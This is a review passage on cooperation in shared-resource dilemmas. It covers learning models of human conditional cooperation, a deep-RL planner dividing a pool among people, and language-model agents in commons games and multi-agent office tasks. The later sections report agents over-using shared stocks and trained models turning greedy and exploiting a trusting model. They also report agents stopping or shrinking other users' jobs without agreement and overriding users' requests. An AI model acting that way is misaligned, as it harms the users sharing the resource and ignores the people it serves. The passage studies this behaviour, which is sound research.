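People in repeated games often cooperate more after a round in which others cooperated. This pattern may reflect reciprocity, but players who consider only their own earnings can also produce it.

Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, demonstrated this with simulated players. Each player has four neighbours and chooses whether to cooperate or defect with all of them at once. Against each neighbour, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The player does not see what the neighbours did. It only compares its average payoff r with a fixed aspiration level A, the payoff it needs to be satisfied:

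s = tanh(β(r − A)).

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the player is. If s is positive, the player becomes more likely to repeat its last action, and if s is negative, less likely. For example, if the player cooperates and the result is satisfactory, its probability of cooperating rises from p to p + (1 − p)s.

Suppose a player with A = 0.5 and β = 0.4 has an even chance of cooperating. If it cooperates and all its neighbours do too, it earns 3, and its chance of cooperating again rises to 88 per cent. If they all defect, it earns 0 and the chance falls to 40 per cent. A player that has cooperated is therefore more likely to do so again if its neighbours cooperated, although it doesn't care about them or know what they did. If it has defected, it earns at least 1, which exceeds A, so it becomes more likely to defect again. Its chance of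 cooperating falls to 40 per cent if its neighbours all defected and to 3 per cent if they all cooperated.

Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation, because only players who have just cooperated cooperate more when others do. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) had found it among people in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, although 25 to 45 per cent of their participants almost always made the same choice whatever their neighbours did. In the simulations, the pattern appeared for aspiration levels between 0 and 1, as long as players were sensitive enough to their payoffs. It persisted when up to half the players always defected. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, found that the same learning rule also roughly reproduces the conditions under which a fixed network helps people cooperate.

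These simulations show that such learning could explain the human data. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) tests how well it does so by fitting several models to the choices of 200 Japanese students. The students played 20 rounds each of a four-person Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-good game. Half kept the same partners throughout and half changed partners every round, which gave four sets of data.

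The researchers compared two models of learning from payoffs with two models of responding directly to others' cooperation, using a score that penalises models for extra parameters. A learning model fitted best in three of the four sets. In the public-good game with fixed partners, the best model was a conditional rule that also took account of the player's own last contribution. The conditional rule without that addition fitted worst in all four sets.

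Payoff learning has less support than the count suggests. In three sets, the learning models and the better conditional rule had similar prediction errors. The best-fitting aspiration levels were also below the lowest possible payoff, so the fitted players were satisfied with every outcome, only to different degrees. In Ezaki and colleagues' simulations, conditional cooperation mostly disappeared among players with such low aspirations. Horita and colleagues reproduced the students' pattern by simulating their fitted models, but the students differed from the earlier moody cooperators because, with fixed partners, even those who had just defected cooperated more if others had cooperated.

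The form of payoff learning also matters. Horita and colleagues tested a rule similar to the one Burton-Chellew, Nax and West had favoured, and found that it fitted worse than all four of their own main models. They suggest that the studies disagree mainly because they used different statistical methods.

If people learn in this way, a rise in cooperation after others cooperate is weak evidence that they want to reciprocate. The same pattern in an agent doesn't show that it is tracking what its partners do. Even a perfect match between people and agents could arise because both respond to their own payoffs. This objection doesn't apply to the strategy method, where people fill in their tables with no earlier payoffs to learn from, although confusion could still explain their answers.

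To distinguish the two explanations in a repeated game, researchers could change a player's earnings without changing the other players' behaviour. For example, they could show everyone what the others harvested and then randomly remove part of one person's catch. Someone who learns only from payoffs would show less restraint after such a loss, while someone who reciprocates would not retaliate against the others for it.

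### Similar cooperation, different strategies

Even when people and agents both cooperate, they may cooperate differently. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of Q-learning agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Players got 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. The researchers combined three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors from 0.5 to 0.95. For people, the discount factor was the chance of another round.

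People cooperated more than agents with standard settings in all twelve combinations of reward and discount factor, and significantly more in eight. People cooperated a little even at the lowest reward and discount factor, where no threat of future defection could make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The agents never cooperated under those conditions. Agents that explored more cooperated more than people when both the reward and the discount factor were very high, so the comparison depends partly on the algorithm's settings.

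Where people and agents both cooperated often, people mainly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects and then always defects. The agents also used tit-for-tat, but hardly ever grim trigger. Many used win-stay, lose-shift, which people seldom use. Others cooperated only after both players had defected, so two such agents alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

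The condition given earlier for win-stay, lose-shift helps to explain the differences in cooperation. With a reward of 32, the discount factor would have to exceed 18/7, which is impossible. With a reward of 40, it has to exceed two thirds, and with 48 only about 0.09. Grim trigger can work with a reward of 32 if the discount factor is at least 0.72. Agents that seldom learn grim trigger therefore have fewer ways to sustain cooperation when the reward is low.

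The strategies that Q-learning agents learned depended partly on how the researchers matched them. When Kasberger and colleagues put the agents in larger groups and changed their partners between games, grim trigger became common and the alternating strategy disappeared. People in such experiments normally change partners between games too, so matching may explain some of the difference between the agents' strategies and people's.

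### Models of people or a subject of their own

Researchers disagree about what these comparisons are for. Hertz and colleagues want to use learning agents as models of people in settings too complicated for standard game theory. They suggest giving agents limits on attention or memory, or motives such as concern for reputation, to find out which produce human-like behaviour. They also acknowledge that agents and people differ greatly, since agents learn gradually from nothing, whereas people reason quickly and bring a lifetime of experience and an evolved brain to the task.

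Kasberger and colleagues study the algorithms for their own sake, because businesses may use them to set prices, and cooperation between sellers can harm customers. They use the human results as a benchmark for judging whether the algorithms cooperate a lot or a little, so the study doesn't fail if algorithms and people behave differently.

Perolat and colleagues present their agents as a way to generate predictions about shared resources when game theory cannot. They describe both their agents and game theory's players as simplified models that emphasise different things, and do not argue that the agents are more realistic.

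What a result means therefore depends on the purpose of the study. If selfish agents deplete a commons that people would have preserved, a researcher modelling people has to change the agents, and could reasonably add a reputation reward as a hypothesis about people. A researcher studying algorithms has instead learned something about how they behave, and adding the reward would be misleading if the aim was to predict what ordinary selfish learners do.

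Researchers also disagree about how closely a model of people has to match them. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues require a model to reproduce broad regularities, in their case that people cooperate when identifiable and less when anonymous. They accept that other models might do this equally well. A stricter approach, which Hertz and colleagues also discuss, is to train artificial players on records of human play so that they imitate people's choices. That should give a closer fit in familiar situations, but imitation alone does not explain why people make those choices.

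Testing a new prediction would be a better check on the reputation model than matching another known result. In one such test, players in Clean Up would all look alike but could see a bar showing the group's average cleaning. The agents would have just as much reason to clean as before, because their reward is calculated using only that average and their own contribution. People might clean less than in the identifiable condition, since nobody could tell who wasn't doing their share.

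## Learned allocation rules tested on people

In the experiments described so far, the learning agents used the resource themselves. A learning program can also act as a planner, dividing the resource among people who then decide what to do with their shares. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained such a planner and tested it on groups of four. People earned more in total under the planner than under three fixed rules, and a one-line formula based on the planner's behaviour did about as well as the planner in the first test.

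### A field of flowers

The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units, which the participants saw as flowers in a field run by a manager. In each round the planner offers each of the four players a share, and may hold some of the pool back. Players keep part of their offer as earnings and return the rest. If R is the pool, eᵢ the offer to player i and cᵢ the amount that player returns, the next pool is

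min(200, R − Σeᵢ + (1 + r)Σcᵢ).

The growth factor r is 0.4, so returned units grow by 40 per cent before they re-enter the pool. A pool that falls to zero cannot recover. The preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), gives r as 1.4 in its main text, but its methods section multiplies returns by 1.4, which is the same 40 per cent growth as in the published version.

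Suppose four players each get 50 units and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned units grow to 58.8, which is the most the planner can hand out in the next round. To keep a full pool at 200, the players would have to return about 143 units in total, or 71 per cent of what they received. Each could then keep about 14.3 units per round, or 571 over 40 rounds. If they all keep everything in the first round, each gets 50 and the game ends.

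Koster and colleagues call the returns "reciprocation", but a selfish player also has a reason to return units if doing so brings larger offers later.

### What fixed rules reward

The three fixed rules mix equal sharing with sharing in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round:

eᵢ = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/Σcⱼ.

The weight w is 1 under the equal rule, 0 under the proportional rule and 0.5 under the mixed rule. After the round above, the offers would be:

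| Rule | Player who returned 14 | Each player who returned 0 | Player who returned 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Mixed | 17.15 | 7.35 | 26.95 |
| Proportional | 19.6 | 0 | 39.2 |

Under the proportional rule, players get back 1.4 times what they returned, as long as the pool is below its maximum. The shared pool then works like four private savings accounts, so there is no dilemma. But anyone who returns nothing, even once, receives nothing for the rest of the game.

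Under the equal rule, returning one more unit brings a player only 0.35 in the next round. The other three get 1.05 units between them, and if they return a fraction f of it, that part grows and comes round again. Each later gain is 1.05f times the one before, so in a long game the returned unit eventually brings the player

0.35 / (1 − 1.05f).

This is more than 1 only if the others return at least 62 per cent of what they get. A selfish player who doubts they will return that much does better by keeping the unit.

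### From recorded players to a planner

Training a planner takes far more games than people could play, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players. They recorded 537 games between people, 303 under fixed or random rules and 234 under a prototype planner. They then trained neural networks with memory to predict what each person would return, given the current offers, the previous returns and the size of the pool.

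Four of the trained networks were selected because they earned a lot under the fixed rules and little under random offers. This favours simulated players that respond well to sensible rules, so good results with them would not have shown that the planner works on people.

The planner was another neural network with a memory, and its reward was the total that the four players kept over 40 rounds. Its design guaranteed that offers were equal in the first round and that the order in which the players were listed made no difference. It trained only with the simulated players and stopped learning before it was tested with people.

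### The first experiment

Koster and colleagues recruited 640 people online and assigned 40 groups of four to each fixed rule and 40 to the planner. The players did not know that the game would last 40 rounds. Their bonus depended on their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, which gave them less reason to plan for the end.

| Allocation | Games in which the pool lasted | Games with all four players active at the end | Gini coefficient of earnings |
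|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Planner | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

It is unclear how often the planner kept all four players active, because the wording of the result is ambiguous. Koster and colleagues report that the pool lasted in 65 per cent of the planner's games (26 of 40), and that 55 per cent "of these" ended with all four players active. Taken literally, that is about 14 games, or 36 per cent of the total. But no whole number of games out of 26 comes to 55 per cent, whereas 22 out of 40 does, so they may have meant 55 per cent of all the games.

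On the lower reading, the planner kept everyone active in only two more groups than the mixed rule did. The average number of active players over the whole game did not differ significantly between the two conditions either.

The planner had a clearer advantage in earnings. Groups earned about 150 per cent more in total under the planner than under the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules, and the earnings were spread more equally among players. Inequality was lower still under the equal and mixed rules, but mainly because most of their pools collapsed and left everyone with little.

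The pool lasted almost as often under the proportional rule as under the planner, but never with all four players remaining. If only one player remains, that player can receive all 200 units, return 143 and keep 57 in every round. The stock then survives because nobody else has access to it, as in the territory of the lone armed agent in Harvest.

### How the planner treats people who keep too much

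The planner divided a full pool almost equally, but when the pool was low, it gave most of the units to the players who had been returning them. To check that the planner was responding to the pool itself, Koster and colleagues gave it false information about the pool's size in games with simulated players. Its offers became about as unequal as those of the proportional rule when they understated the pool by 90 per cent, and more equal when they overstated it.

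The planner typically excluded players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then readmitted them with a generous offer. Koster and colleagues compare this with generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. Both punish briefly, then give the offender another chance. But how readily the planner forgave players also depended on the state of the pool, and the planner sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount, which tit-for-tat would not do.

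Withholding a player's share hurts only that player, as a fine does, and the planner can give the share to others who are likely to return it.

The shortest exclusions would not deter a calculating player, though. Someone who keeps a full offer of 50 takes three and a half times the sustainable 14.3. If the planner then excludes them for two rounds, they have 50 after three rounds, compared with 43 for someone who kept 14.3 each round. Holding back yields more only if the exclusion lasts at least three rounds. People who returned units after shorter exclusions must have had some other reason, or had not worked this out.

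Koster and colleagues suggest that the planner coaxed people into returning more. They found that its offers were most closely related to what players returned in the same round, after seeing the offer, and not to what they had returned before. But nobody can return more than they receive, so larger offers would tend to go with larger returns even if generosity did not make anyone more willing to give back. A better test would vary the readmission offers at random and check whether people return a larger fraction of the generous ones.

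### A rule that fits on one line

The planner's network is hard to explain to the people it governs, so Koster and colleagues looked for a simple rule that would behave similarly. They kept the formula for the fixed rules but let the weight on equal sharing depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)^k.

In games with simulated players, total earnings were highest with k at about 22. With such a large exponent, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full:

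| Pool | Weight on equal sharing | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

In the earlier example, the two players who returned nothing left a pool of 58.8. Under this rule they would get almost nothing, while the other two would get 19.6 and 39.2. If the other two return everything each round, the pool grows to 82, 115, 161 and then 200, when all four players get 50 again. The exclusion has lasted four rounds, although the rule doesn't specify how long to punish anyone.

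The simulations also showed why the pool has to be nearly full before the rule readmits people. Players readmitted earlier receive too little to contribute much. Participants could return only whole units, so someone offered less than 1 unit could return nothing.

A patient free-rider could exploit the rule, because it excludes free-riders only when the other players do not make up for them. If three players return all 50 of their units, the pool refills at once, and the rule offers the fourth player another 50 even if that player has never returned anything.

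### Later experiments

In the second experiment, 40 new groups played under each of three managers: the proportional rule, the simple rule and the planner. Total earnings did not differ significantly between the planner and the simple rule, and both led to higher total earnings than the proportional rule. Earnings were most equal under the simple rule.

For the third experiment, Koster and colleagues built new simulated players from 990 recorded games and trained a new planner on them. With 80 groups per condition, this planner produced higher total earnings but also more inequality than the simple rule.

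Players nevertheless rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than the planner, and were more willing to play under it again. Each person played under only one manager, so the ratings come from different people and nobody chose between the two. The researchers also explained to players how the simple rule worked, but described only the planner's goal, which was for all players to earn as much as possible. Having an explanation may therefore account for some of the difference in ratings.

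The fourth experiment tested whether the planner would keep working as people got used to it. Eighty groups each played three games in a row, half under the new planner and half under the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Total earnings were higher under the planner in all three games, and the gap widened because earnings rose under the planner and fell under the proportional rule.

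Players under the proportional rule had read that the field would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29 per cent of each offer but, as in Moir's earlier experiment, knowing the sustainable amount was not enough. Koster and colleagues did not test the simple rule in this experiment, so it is unclear whether people would learn to exploit its weakness over several games.

### Simulated players on a network

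*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Qin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the idea to 50 players linked in a network. Each player is the centre of a small pool shared with their neighbours, so most players belong to several pools. Cooperators contribute to all of their pools, the contributions grow, and the planner divides each pool among its members. Players need a minimum of resources to cooperate, so poor players can become trapped.

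No people took part. At each step, a simulated player compares its latest payoff with that of a random neighbour and copies the neighbour's choice with probability

1 / (1 + exp(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)).

A player has an 88 per cent chance of copying a neighbour who earned 2 more. These players respond to a planner only through such comparisons of earnings, so they cannot resent an unfair offer or reciprocate a generous one.

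Equal sharing drove both cooperation and resources to nearly zero. Proportional sharing kept about half the players cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks where a few players have many neighbours, the learned planner brought cooperation close to 100 per cent within 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

Qin and colleagues had the planner imitate hand-written rules early in training, so it did not discover this from scratch. Seven of eight training runs succeeded when those rules included a version of Koster and colleagues' simple rule, compared with none of eight when the planner imitated only equal and proportional sharing.

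Qin and colleagues also distilled their planner into simpler rules. The more successful one depends on how rich a neighbourhood is and how many neighbours the player at its centre has. It mostly shares in proportion to contributions, but lets players with few neighbours keep more of their own pool and shares more equally around well-connected players. In 20,000-step tests on new networks, this rule kept cooperation high on all four network types, while the neural planner's results deteriorated on two.

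For networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, their rule gives equal sharing a weight of 40 per cent in the poorest neighbourhoods and no more than about 12 per cent elsewhere. By contrast, Koster and colleagues' rule, which was tested on people, shares equally only when the pool is nearly full. In the network game, players who fall below the minimum cannot cooperate, so the planner has a reason to protect the poor early. How equally to share a scarce resource therefore seems to depend on whether people who have dropped out can come back.

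### One game and one pool of participants

Koster and colleagues recruited the participants in all four experiments from one website, and all of them lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. The simulated players imitate people from the same source. The simulated players predicted the behaviour of new groups well, including under the simple rule, which was not part of their training, but these groups came from the same population and played the same game.

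*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of such methods, warns that simulated players that imitate people can be unreliable outside the conditions in which researchers recorded those people. For example, they may miss a sudden change that occurs once enough people adopt a new behaviour. People who know that their choices will train a planner might also behave strategically to influence it.

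The game also gives the planner powers that few real managers have. Players cannot take more than the planner offers, and the planner sees exactly what each of them returns. A fisheries manager who set quotas this way would still have to stop people from fishing without a quota.

### Who chooses the goal

Koster and colleagues rewarded their planner for total earnings, so one player keeping 57 units per round scored the same as four players keeping 14.3 each. The planner still tended to keep several people in the game. Simulations suggest this was because lone players returned more than the pool needed, and anything above 200 was lost, whereas groups of four returned close to the ideal 71 per cent. Greater equality was therefore partly a by-product of avoiding waste. When the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the planner's reward, simulated earnings became more equal but the total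 fell.

Somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome, as with the reward model trained on ranked episodes. One option is to let the players vote. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to win votes in a public-good game where one player often started each round with more money than the other three. The planner learned to reward people for contributing a large share of what they had, and to pay almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. It won 62 per cent of the votes against human referees who had practised for about an hour.

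The same study shows why the planner had to be trained on data from people. Another version was trained with simulated players that maximised their own earnings. It favoured the three poorer players so strongly that the richer one stopped contributing, which left the group worse off. People preferred the planner trained with players that imitated humans, by 57 per cent to 43.

A majority can vote for a rule that treats a minority badly. Tacchetti and colleagues add that researchers still have to choose whose votes to collect and how to combine them. They consider such planners unready for real-world use, and the voting study rejects letting one make policy without human intervention.

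## Language-model agents sharing a resource

The agents in the Harvest experiments start training with no prior knowledge. A language model, by contrast, has already learned to predict human writing, including plenty about overfished seas and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and has been further trained to follow instructions. Most researchers who put such models in a commons dilemma describe the game in a prompt and ask for a decision, without changing the model's weights. If these agents hold back, they are probably drawing on what people have written about shared resources, since they have not learned restraint by depleting one. When agents are trained or selected based on the consequences of their choices, restraint often declines.

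A prompted agent can still react to events within a game, because the results go into its next prompt. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a commons simulation where agents read how well their peers have done. Each round, the agents also propose harvesting rules in plain language and vote on them. What an agent learns this way lasts only while it stays in the prompt.

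### A lake with five fishers

Much of this work starts from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, fishing ends permanently. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

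A full lake yields 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, so each agent can catch 120 tons over a twelve-month game. Suppose the group always takes half the stock and divides it equally, and one agent takes a single extra ton. The lake then has 98 tons the next month instead of 100, and everyone's share falls by 0.2 tons from then on. An agent that takes the extra ton in the first month therefore loses 2.2 tons over the rest of the game. As long as the others keep to the rule, over-fishing brings a net gain only from the eighth month. An agent that expects the others to empty the lake has the usual reason to take the fish before they do.

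Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each version, and counted how often the resource lasted all twelve months. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with 8 runs out of 15, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. For eight of the thirteen models in the main comparison, the resource never lasted that long. The smallest models emptied it in the first month, so each agent got 20 tons instead of a possible 120.

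Discussion reduced over-use by 21 per cent, though by an odd measure. The published formula counts an action as over-use only if a single agent takes more than the sustainable catch for the whole group, so five agents that empty a full lake by taking 20 tons each would not count as over-using it.

The resource lasted significantly longer when agents received a hint that Piatti and colleagues call universalization, after the moral idea of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. As quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), the hint says that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount, which the program calculates. The improvement could therefore come from the arithmetic or from the moral idea. The arithmetic may well have mattered, since Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses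 to poor reasoning about long-term effects.

In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a way of harvesting before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The resource lasted in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 without the newcomer, and the equality score fell from 94 to 72. In one of the more successful runs, the newcomer harvested heavily at first and cut back after the others had talked to it, which looks like persuasion. The published averages don't show whether the original four made their own restraint depend on what the newcomer did, which a test of reciprocity would need to establish.

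These models date from 2024 or earlier, and much more capable ones have replaced them. Two 2026 studies tested newer models in different commons games, so their results are not comparable with GovSim's survival rates.

### Hundreds of agents with written strategies

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models write strategies in advance instead of choosing each move. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are small versions of recent models. They prompted each model to describe either a selfish strategy or one that served the group, and then to turn its description into a computer program. Programs take little compute to run, so hundreds of them could play together.

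The programs played a public-good game, a collective-risk game in which everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute, and a commons game. In the commons game, n players share a stock S, which starts at its capacity k. A restrained player takes S/(2n) and a greedy one takes S/n. If m players hold back, the amount left is S′ = S × m/(2n), and the next round's stock is

min(S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k), k).

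If everyone holds back, half the stock remains and grows back completely. One round of universal greed destroys it.

The temptation to be greedy is much stronger in larger groups. Suppose one player is greedy for all 20 rounds while the others always hold back. In a group of four, the stock drops to 84 per cent of capacity after one round and keeps falling, and the greedy player gets only about 15 per cent more than it would have by holding back. In a group of 64, the stock stays above 98 per cent of capacity, and the greedy player gets almost twice as much as it would have by holding back.

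Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by its model and its attitude, selfish or collective. After playing in random groups, each user compared results with another and was more likely to copy the other's model and attitude if the other had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible group total to 100 per cent for the best.

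| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Commons | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The models could write restrained strategies when asked. In the commons game, groups using only collective strategies from Claude or GPT did well at every size up to 256, although Gemini's reached only half the possible welfare in groups of 64. Problems arose when users copied whoever earned most. In small groups, collective users sometimes met only one another by chance and did so well that others copied them, but this is rare in groups of 64. The simulation also leaves out that real users may stay with a familiar product or dislike a selfish one.

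Willis and colleagues tested conditional behaviour by running each program against all 5,461 possible histories of what three other players might have done over up to six rounds, a method similar to the strategy method used with people. In the public-good game, the collective strategies from Claude and GPT were closest on average to a rule of contributing if at least one other player had just done so. Gemini's were closest to contributing only if all three had. In the commons game, the programs seemed to respond mainly to the remaining stock and much less to the other players. Such a program responds the same way whether overharvesting or a bad season reduced the stock, so its restraint is not reciprocity.

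### A shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared electricity store. Each agent needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and has 7.25 kWh of surplus from the day, so the group needs another 11 kWh. With capacity K and current level S, the store regains

rS(1 − S/K)

each day, where r is the rate of renewal. Regrowth is fastest, at rK/4, when the store is half full, which is where it starts. The researchers held demand fixed and changed r, so that peak regrowth ranged from 13.75 kWh a day down to 9.17.

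Each agent had a prompt with instructions to keep its own supply going throughout the run and a warning that heavy use could reduce the store's capacity for everyone. Agents could switch off some of their demand, but they couldn't communicate or see what the others took.

When peak regrowth covered the group's needs, agents could take everything they needed without restraint, and the store stayed at or very near a healthy level. When peak regrowth was only 10 kWh, all three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) drew the store below half. At 9.17 kWh, it ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. Leaving aside wear on the store, each agent could have prevented this by giving up less than half a kilowatt-hour a night, under 5 per cent of its demand.

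Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four self-interested users would do under the same rules. Such users kept the store healthy with a discount factor of 0.95 but drained it about as badly as the models did with a factor of 0.90, so selfishness alone doesn't account for the collapse. The calculation considers only simple policies, in which users contribute, switch off and request fixed fractions, so the exact figures call for some caution. The researchers conclude that the models behaved like impatient optimisers, but add that poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth could have produced the same result. Extra reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46 to 10 per cent but did not help the other two models.

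The paper calls the outcome a coordination failure. It was also simple over-use, since the agents could have avoided it without agreeing on roles or timing if each had asked for a little less.

### Training in the dilemma itself

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, did change the models' weights. They had language models play many games from the same random starting conditions, then made the choices from better-than-average games more probable. Each agent's score counted only its own points. One of the three games was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They removed its name and relabelled the moves A and B so that a model could not recall the standard advice.

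In the other two games, players divide items that they value differently. If there are q items and the players ask for p₁ and p₂, the first receives

q × p₁ / max(q, p₁ + p₂).

Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other, with the roles assigned at random every round. If both players always ask for all ten, each gets five hats, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player who values the hats less always lets the other have them, the average is 50. A player who gives way loses points in that round and gains overall only if the partner gives way in later rounds.

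The models started with cooperative tendencies, but training on their own points made them greedy, and average rewards moved to the level of mutual greed in all three games. The training weakened any restraint they had learned from human text. Independent learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma usually end up defecting in a similar way. The trained models could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that had not had this training and was too trusting at its low reasoning setting.

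Piche and colleagues got a different result with Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method that Duque and colleagues developed for small networks. Language models trained this way cooperated with each other and punished greedy partners. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a self-interested learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. This experiment is close to the test suggested earlier for groups with social motives, and its result is good evidence of reciprocity between two players.

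These games had no resource that could run out. No published study appears to have used reinforcement learning to train language models on a renewable stock shared by a larger group.

### Separate agents on everyday tasks

Language models already strain some shared resources. Willis and colleagues mention programs that gathered training data from small code-hosting websites so aggressively that they knocked some of the sites offline. In ordinary office tasks, though, separate agents seem to fail mostly in ways other than overusing a shared resource.

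The best evidence comes from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a paper from the Fellows Program at Anthropic, which makes Claude. It compared a single coordinator acting for every user with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. It tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on four kinds of task, though not every model on every task. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome except in the last row.

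| Task | Separate agents | Coordinator | Main problem for the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 30% | 64% | Some never acted, and others spent on work they didn't finish |
| Programmers merge code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | They ignored which changes mattered most |
| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic, with facts spread over several calls | 70% | 85% | They avoided moving routine appointments |
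| Friends share an order or booking | Honoured a particular request about half as often | – | They completed the order before reading messages |

The computing budget most resembles a commons, because tokens that one agent spends are gone for the others. But it does not regrow overnight, so saving tokens is useful only if an agent later uses them better. For example, four jobs might each need half the budget and be worth nothing until complete. If all four start together, each gets halfway and the whole budget is wasted, although two could have finished. Overspending is part of the problem, but the remedy is to choose which jobs to run.

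Larger teams also did worse because many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. Idle agents spare the budget, but counting that as restraint would be a mistake.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher group scores than other episodes of the same scenario, so an aggressive act towards one user could still improve the allocation. Time-outs in the original Harvest experiment similarly helped the stock without making anyone more cooperative.

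Paliskara and colleagues next added a lead agent with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Every user still had a separate agent, which suggests that the lack of priorities had hurt the teams more than the conflict of interest.

In the clinic, the agents made nearly the opposite mistake to over-use. An urgent patient could get a place only if an agent moved a routine appointment and rebooked the patient who held it. Opus 5's agents often chose a later day instead, even when they had all the facts. Clearer instructions raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator's rate was 84.3 per cent, but it did not get the same instructions.

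In the group orders, the problem was largely timing. In at least 94 per cent of completed episodes, the relevant request had gone to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view in only 47 to 67 per cent. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed episodes succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they simply ran them again. Agents also overrode somebody's request in most episodes, but Paliskara and colleagues do not establish that this caused the poor results.

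Even agents with a common goal can interfere with one another's work. In experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, teams of agents built computer games together. As teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller fraction of their proposed code changes made it into the finished program. Naming one agent chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad under every arrangement.
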